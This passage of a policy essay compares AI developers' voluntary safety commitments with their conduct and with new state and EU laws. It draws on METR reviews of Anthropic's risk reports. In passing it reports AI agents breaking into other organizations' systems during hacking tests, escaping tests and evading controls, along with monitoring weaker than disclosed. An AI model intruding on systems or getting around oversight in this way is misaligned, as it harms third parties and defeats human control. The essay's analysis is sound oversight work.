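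Some of these edits may reflect lessons learned, and a company can loosen its public wording while tightening its internal practice. The SaferAI team points out that outsiders cannot tell whether either is true unless the company explains the change. Anthropic published its reasons when it ended its duty to pause, so critics could at least respond to them.

### Conduct under the White House commitments

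In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the earliest set of promises that researchers have compared with companies' conduct. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For instance, they split the commitment on research into societal risks into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

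For each company and indicator, the researchers looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They gave a 1 if the evidence was enough to show that the company had done what it promised and a 0 if not. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores.

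Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. That commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Across the 16 companies, the researchers found adequate evidence for only about eight of 48 possible points. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company might also keep quiet about its defenses to avoid helping thieves, and Wang and colleagues note that some signatories hardly develop models. The 17 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unguarded, but strong evidence that the public could not check whether the weights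 were protected, more than a year after most of the companies had signed.

Companies can describe security more exactly than most of their safety work, yet outsiders found the least proof there, which suggests that precise promises may not be enough for outsiders to tell whether companies keep them. In the SaferAI study, the peer ceiling for security measures was 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for safeguards against misuse, because companies could borrow established cybersecurity methods.

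Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did to meet each part and whether they would have done it without the commitment. The White House had not asked companies for such a report.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on what they do as well as what they promise. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent experts graded nine companies, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026).

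eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-. The best grade for existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most extreme dangers, was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed that category.

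The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The top three companies in the index are among these four. A company that promises a lot and later retracts some of it can still rank above one that never promised much.

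The index is a poor measure of whether companies keep their commitments, partly because it also covers subjects that have little to do with frontier safety policies. Krishan reports, for example, that the panel criticized the top-ranked company, Anthropic, for "questionable military engagements". A single grade for all this may help an investor or a journalist compare companies, but it does not show which promise a company broke.

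### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Someone has to examine a company's argument to judge whether its risk is as low as it claims. Anthropic published its second Risk Report under the new policy on 14 August 2026. It rated the catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

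Anthropic based its case on eight claims. Among them are that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that the bad tendencies it knows about would do little harm, and that a severe hidden flaw affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely. Others concern the protections that would probably limit the damage if a model misbehaved.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

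Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A mechanic might similarly guess that an old car is safe because it cannot go faster than 20 kilometers an hour, and add that the garage's inspection did not show whether the brakes work. Both judgments can be true, but the low top speed is no longer reassuring once somebody fits a better engine. Anthropic releases more capable models every few months, so a judgment that one model is safe because its capabilities are limited may not hold for the next.

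Examples withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most important finding for other outsiders, because someone who read only the published report, however carefully, would have formed too favorable an impression and had no way to discover it.

In March, METR (2026) found problems in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including doubts about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research by Opus 4.6, or by its less capable models, was very low. METR judged the support for this conclusion inadequate and criticized the staff survey behind it. It then reviewed planned changes that it expected Anthropic to make in the public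 version. Outside review therefore seems to have improved the document, though only after Anthropic had published it.

### More access, less to publish

METR saw much more in its next review, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because Anthropic gave it extensive private data. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That right proved useful because Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

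Readers can follow the October review from evidence to conclusion, but it was shallow. The November assessment was much deeper, but it drew on redacted evidence, so readers have to take much of it on trust, much as they do with a financial auditor who sees private accounts and publishes an opinion. METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain what to make of it.

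A company can cite an outside evaluation even if no one has checked whether it kept its commitments. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, with ten business days of access and five tasks. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information. METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. Like the Opus 5.5 tests, the pilot was not an audit of whether companies had kept their promises.

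A company can miss incidents even when it searches for them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further case of similar severity.

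Anthropic's staff, not METR, came across the fourth incident, and they did so because an outsider was going to look. No score measures this benefit of outside review.

### What critics and developers say

Critics of these policies say that the thresholds are vague, that companies grade themselves, and that companies often face no penalty for breaking a promise or missing a deadline. The studies support most of these criticisms. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures carry no penalties, which lets a company sign up and then do little. The Seoul signatories that had published no framework by late 2025 had missed their deadline by most of a year, and the commitments include no sanction for this. Some promises now carry legal penalties for the largest developers.

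The industry's main reply is that firm rules would be worse. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, which worries about less careful competitors much as Anthropic did when it ended its duty to pause. Cohere rejects thresholds for AI that acts autonomously or copies itself because it says research on those dangers is too immature to show how they would lead to harm. Cohere has a point about the science, but immature research leaves the danger uncertain, and a company could respond by testing for the danger.

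In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a list of complaints about the company posted by Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct. Calvin objected to the end of Anthropic's duty to pause and to a second, weaker safety framework that, he said, did not bind the company at all on the internal use of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply and summarizes Amodei's defense of both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei accepted that some other items on the list were mistakes, but argued that the past year's costly safety measures far outweighed them. He named Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law and its "very strong biological safeguards".

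Sacrifices are good evidence that a company means what it says, and it would be unfair to judge Anthropic only by the clauses it deleted. But Amodei's example of biological safeguards also shows how little outsiders can see. The Next Web reported that Anthropic, in its August Risk Report, disclosed running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. The risk may have been small, since contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, and Anthropic's plans for these safeguards had allowed exemptions for vetted users. Still, the public was unaware of a large gap in the safeguards for eleven months, and learned of it only because Anthropic reported it.

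### Are dated promises easier to check?

The record only partly supports the idea that fixed, dated, procedural promises are easier to check than promises about acceptable risk, as they should be if vagueness is the main problem.

| Promise or claim | What happened | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework by early 2025 | Six companies still had none in late 2025 | They looked |
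| xAI: share evaluation results | Grok 4 came out without a model card | They looked |
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Reports in February and August 2026 | They looked |
| Anthropic, under its 2023 policy: test every three months | It finished one round three days late | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Anthropic: keep its protections against biological weapons at least as strong | Filters were off for some contractors' use for eleven months | Anthropic disclosed it |
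| White House signatories: protect model weights, including against insiders | Unknown at 11 of 16 companies | Mostly, they could not |
| Anthropic: catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | METR tentatively agreed | A reviewer read the confidential report |

The first three promises support the idea. Anyone can check them online in a few minutes, and a company that misses one cannot plausibly claim that it met the standard under its own interpretation. Checking the last claim required specialists with confidential access, and their conclusion was a best guess.

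The rows in between are evidence against it. A testing schedule is a fixed, procedural rule, yet outsiders know about the three-day delay only because Anthropic admitted it. Whether an insider-threat program exists is a yes-or-no question, but Wang and colleagues still did not find one. Keeping these promises produces nothing the public can see. When a company carries out a procedure privately, outsiders depend on its honesty almost as much as they do when it judges risk.

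A safety report can be published on time and still be poor. Anthropic issued its February report on schedule, but METR then found that one of the report's main sections did not support its own conclusion. A less scrupulous company could meet the same schedule with a short report that offers only reassurance.

Naver scored 90 percent in the SaferAI study for how precisely it scheduled its tests, which are due every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Anthropic abandoned a similar rule in 2024. Yet Naver's policy as a whole scored 10 percent, second from the bottom. A precise timetable shows when a company will test its models, but the tests may still be too weak to find anything.

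However, a fixed duty to report can lead a company to disclose more than the duty requires. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about Anthropic, thought the August report disclosed much that the company could have left out. The disclosures he discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* include a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and training in which grading put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Few readers would have guessed that either had happened. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing to be candid, but another company could meet the same reporting schedule while disclosing less.

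Outsiders can easily check whether a company met a deadline, but meeting it proves little about safety by itself. Deadlines are useful largely because they give outsiders something to review. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's February argument because Anthropic had written it down and formally stated a conclusion. If the policy had required only that risk be acceptable, Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion in a meeting, and METR would have had nothing to review.

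## Which duties are now law, and who enforces them?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. All four laws divide duties into two tiers. The three state laws also take a company's revenue into account, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not do in their own policies.

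### Compute and revenue

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

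The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally also defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment replaced that definition with one based on revenue. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows little opposition to the Illinois bill, with votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house.

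Suppose a start-up with thirty employees trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $20 million a year. It is a frontier developer and must meet the lower tier of duties. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, it must meet the upper tier from January 2028. A second start-up that finds a more efficient method and builds an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any of the three laws, whatever its revenue.

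California's legislators knew about this gap. They wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend annually, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Thresholds based on computing power meet both criteria well, unlike capability thresholds, which depend on uncertain tests.

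The revenue test accounts for developer capacity only through a single threshold, so a company with $600 million in revenue owes the same duties as one with $60 billion. Under the Covenant, a state's duties would grow many times over across the same range of resources.

### What every frontier developer owes

A frontier developer of any size must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A small developer does not have to include anything about dangerous capabilities. But it must report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

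California and Illinois also forbid frontier developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. These provisions cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department who finds a problem must rely on general whistleblower law. In California, if a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

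These duties are a fixed floor in the sense that they apply whatever the developer earns. But the main penalty clauses in all three states name only large frontier developers, so most of the duties carry no penalty for small ones. If the first start-up in the example hid an incident, it would break the law but would not face the fine that a large company would. An employee it punished could still sue in California.

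### What large developers owe

A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. Its transparency reports must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part.

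Every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. In California, it may choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but in New York and Illinois, the state must agree to the change.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
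| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

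In all three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and pay the cost of supervising them.

The states define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same advice, but not a rival's chatbot, which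 rules out one form of the marginal-risk argument. A company could still put a competitor clause in its framework, because the states do not prescribe how much risk it may accept.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

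OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without any known injury, so only the last category could apply. The models did get around controls, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the models used hacking rather than deception, or that a test of hacking ability was designed to elicit such behavior. Either argument might fail, but it is odd that the duty to report one of the most alarming incidents of 2026 should depend on them. The public would not necessarily know whether a company had filed a report, since incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in January 2027.

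### When a company's own promises become law

All three states require a large developer to publish its own framework and comply with it. Breaking a commitment in the framework is a violation even if the commitment went beyond what the state required.

Anthropic once finished a quarterly round of tests three days late, and the only consequence under its voluntary policy was a disclosure. If it had made the same promise in a framework under SB 53, California's attorney general could have sued. A rival that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would have had no specific deadline to miss. The law therefore gives companies a reason to remove dates and numbers, the details that make a promise easiest to check.

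The strength of that reason depends on the consequences of a breach. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.005 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Few large companies would rewrite a policy to avoid such a fine. A public lawsuit that accuses a company of ignoring its own safety rules could do far more damage, so the company's lawyers would probably advise it to write those rules cautiously.

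California and New York put some limits on how little a company can promise. Its framework must cover all ten subjects. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules on reporting and publication. In both states, a company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. xAI did not have to explain why it dropped and softened commitments in August 2025, but it would have to today if it met the size tests and the changes were material.

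The duty to justify a change resembles the rule on retrogressive measures in human rights law, but the justification doesn't have to convince anyone. A company also has up to 30 days to publish the new text, so the public may learn of a weaker rule after the company has begun to follow it. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a stricter deadline, requiring publication by the day a change takes effect.

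No state sets a maximum level of risk, so a developer could comply fully by choosing a threshold it never expects to reach, as it could under the Seoul commitments.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer may require that the work happen on its premises and may forbid note-taking.

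The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy.

An audit like this would answer many questions that outsiders currently cannot. An auditor with access to the records could check whether a round of tests finished on time, or whether a program to catch insider threats exists. But the audit covers compliance with the law, which mostly means compliance with the company's own framework. An auditor therefore has far more chances to find a deviation at a company with forty measurable targets than at one with vague aims. Audits will make specific promises more credible but also riskier, unless the state or the industry settles on a common minimum that every framework has to contain.

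### Europe's two tiers

The AI Act classifies AI models rather than companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one indication that a model is general-purpose is computing power of more than 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out.

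The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely across the EU. The law presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. *GPAI models* quotes Article 55, which requires the provider to test the model (including with adversarial methods), assess and mitigate systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the Commission and protect the model against attack.

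The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by decision. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the criteria, which include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The EU, unlike the American states, can therefore apply its upper-tier duties to a model that is dangerous despite modest training. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

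Europe's presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of the American compute threshold and has no revenue test. The second start-up in the example, whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, has no duties in California, but it has all the upper-tier duties in Europe if it offers the model there. Releasing the model as open source might exempt it from some lower-tier duties, but not from the duties for systemic risk. The European rule is harder on a company with thirty employees, but more sensible for the people at risk, because the developer's size makes no difference to them.

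### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states its duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the details. Most of the relevant providers have signed it. Under Article 55, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that uses another method must show the Commission that the method is adequate.

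The Code's safety chapter fixes the main steps. According to the Future of Life Institute, its first commitment is to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" safety framework to keep systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI says that, to follow the Code, it reports on each covered model, decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and reviews the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it must write a plan to correct this.

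The amount of work each step requires varies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes the principle that risk assessment and mitigation should be "proportionate to the risks". Signatories should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, because both affect how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI, for instance, does not have to update a report if it can show the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

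CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". This minimum is unusual because "state-of-the-art" rises as the best developers improve. Every signatory must meet it in full today, and it may require more next year. In rights law, Eide's version of the minimum core would also rise, but with each country's income. The Code's standard depends on what the whole field has learned to do, so a company that lags behind cannot keep it low by staying poor or careless. If all the leading companies relaxed their safety practices together, though, the Commission would find it harder to argue that the state of the art had not fallen.

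### The Commission's powers

The upper-tier duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers designed to escalate, starting with requests for documents and information. Refusing a request can be enough to bring a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

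The European Commission can then evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand any access the company's employees have, including to the weights and source code. It can require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. It may appoint outside experts, and when judging their independence it considers any ownership or staff they share with the company and any contracts they had with it in the previous 12 months. METR, by contrast, has relied on Anthropic's agreement for what it could see and publish.

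If a model is inadequately protected, the Commission can order safeguards, restrict sales, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it has found a breach on an initial review of the evidence. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

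Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU therefore considers a company's size when penalizing a breach but hardly at all when setting the duty, while the American states do the reverse.

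The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when these discussions are not enough. The UN Committee also works mainly through dialogue with the states it reviews, but it has no comparable powers to use when dialogue fails.

### Separate documents for separate duties

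Some companies have responded to these laws by keeping two policies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Code. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond the law.

The legal document is broader in one respect, because it uses California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. For example, a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would count only under the legal document.

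In other respects OpenAI promises less in the legal document. The document's third and highest tier for hacking closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but it omits the instruction to halt further development. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. The document doesn't list safeguards for each tier; OpenAI promises only to fit them to the model's capability and deployment. The document also applies mainly to released models, and to internal models only in some cases.

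OpenAI's duty to halt, the strictest promise in either document, appears only in the document that OpenAI describes as voluntary. If OpenAI breached that duty by continuing to develop a Critical model, California's attorney general would struggle to show that the company had failed to comply with its official framework, though he could point out that OpenAI describes the two documents as explaining its practices "together". He might have a better case if OpenAI had falsely told the public that it had halted, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in.

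Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin criticized the compliance framework as weaker and said it did not bind Anthropic at all on internal use. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a company manages the risks of internal use. If Calvin is right, Anthropic described how it manages those risks without making a firm promise, which the wording of the law may well allow.

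There is a reasonable case for keeping voluntary promises in a separate document from legal duties. A company might stop making ambitious promises if each one exposed it to a lawsuit, and a voluntary policy lets it try out rules before anyone knows whether they work. But the separation also means that a company faces the least legal risk when it breaks or deletes the promises the public has heard most about, such as pausing.

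### Enforcement so far

The main public complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it, so the dispute was about what the company had meant by the wording of its framework. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case. Three months later, OpenAI published its separate legal framework, which is less specific about safeguards, so the same complaint would be harder to make today.

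The US government has no comparable law for frontier AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and change how the company designs its models.

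Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC's power over deceptive practices can reach a voluntary promise that SB 53 does not cover. If a company advertised that it monitored every agent and did not, it would not matter to the FTC which of the company's policies contained the claim. But a company that had promised nothing would have deceived nobody, so companies again have an incentive to promise less. The FTC's power over unfair practices does not depend on promises, but it requires substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. That test is hard to apply to harm that has not happened yet and would fall on people who never bought the product.

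The European Commission may soon test its enforcement powers. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

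The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the break-ins. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading fits the purpose of the law, because a model that breaks into a stranger's network does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. If the Commission or the courts reject it, Europe's duties will have roughly the same gap as the companies' own policies, under which developers had the fewest obligations while they were finding out what a model could do.

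### Who has the last word?

| Who judges | The question they decide | Evidence they can use | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Committee, under the Covenant | Has the state done enough with what it has? | Mainly the state's own reports | Public criticism and recommendations |
| The company, under its voluntary policy | Has a model crossed a threshold, and is the risk acceptable? | Everything the company knows | Whatever the company decides |
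| Auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | Has the company met the law's requirements and followed its framework? | Unredacted documents | A published report with redactions |
| State attorney general | Has the company broken the law or its own framework? | Filings, incident reports and whistleblowers, among others | A lawsuit for up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |
| FTC | Has the company treated customers unfairly or deceived them? | Documents and testimony | Legal action and orders to change its practices |
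| European Commission | Has the company adequately assessed and reduced systemic risk? | Documents and the model itself | Large fines, or removal of the model from the market |

The UN Committee can tell a government that its best efforts were inadequate, but it cannot fine anyone. An American attorney general can seek a fine, but has no ground to object to a weak framework if the company followed it. Only the Commission can both reject a company's view of acceptable risk and punish the company for acting on it.

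The narrower American question is easier for a court to answer. A judge in California would only have to decide whether the company did what it had written, much as in a contract dispute, and not how much risk from a pathogen is tolerable. South Africa's judges faced a similar problem of setting a threshold, and declined to define a minimum core partly because they lacked the information to say how much water or shelter was enough. The Commission has taken on this harder kind of question, and will rely heavily on methods the companies themselves developed to answer it.

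The burden of proof also differs. A state that falls below the minimum core must prove that it lacked the means, and a provider in Europe must be able to show that it complies, whether through the Code or in another way. An American attorney general must prove the violation, usually from records the company wrote and still holds.

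## What should be fixed, and what should grow?

A policy with a fixed floor and scaling duties needs a short list of things that every frontier developer owes from the start, and a rule for what more it owes as its models or resources grow. Rights law offers a structure for such a policy but none of the content. The closest precedent is *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025), which connects progressive realization with the climate principle that countries with greater means should do more, but it is about states, not developers. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) also combines thresholds that trigger new obligations with duties that increase gradually, but its subject is the possible consciousness of AI systems. Nobody appears to have applied rights law's minimum core to developers' safety policies, so any such policy is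 an untested proposal.

### Four tests for a floor

A duty is a good candidate for the fixed minimum if it does well on four tests. It should bind every covered developer alike. The smallest developer should be able to meet it now, because otherwise some developers will be permanently in breach or the list of exceptions will keep growing. An outsider should be able to check compliance. And a developer should still have good reason to comply after a rival has stopped, or the minimum will fail when competition is most intense.

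A candidate has to reduce the danger as well as pass all four tests. A duty to publish an email address, for example, would easily pass all four without protecting anyone.

### Bans on uses and systems

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. With less than a month left, governments do not appear to have reached an agreement.

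The campaign defines a red line as a ban on a use or behavior of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It endorses no particular line, but its examples of possible bans on uses include mass surveillance, letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. Its examples for behavior include systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control.

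Bans like these apply to everyone, and a small developer can obey most of them at no cost by not doing what they forbid. Many are also worth obeying when a rival doesn't. If one company sells a mass surveillance system, a second company that refuses to build another still spares the people its system would have watched. A company will sometimes keep such a limit even when doing so is expensive. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites a case from early 2026 in which Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

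Checking compliance is harder, and much depends on the wording. Anyone can talk to a chatbot and find out whether it claims to be human. But another of the campaign's examples would ban deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction, and a good chemistry tutor facilitates it slightly. Somebody has to decide how much help is too much, which brings back capability thresholds and the difficulty of testing for them. The ban on unauthorized self-improvement has a different weakness, because a company that wants its models to build better successors can authorize them to.

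Supporting red lines in general also requires little of a company. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) is among the signatories, but by late 2025 it had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

A fixed minimum suits only the few bans that an outsider could enforce without measuring what a model can do, such as the ban on posing as a human. Bans on dangerous systems fit better at the top of the scaling duties, where the Shanghai framework puts its red lines.

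### A cap on tolerable risk

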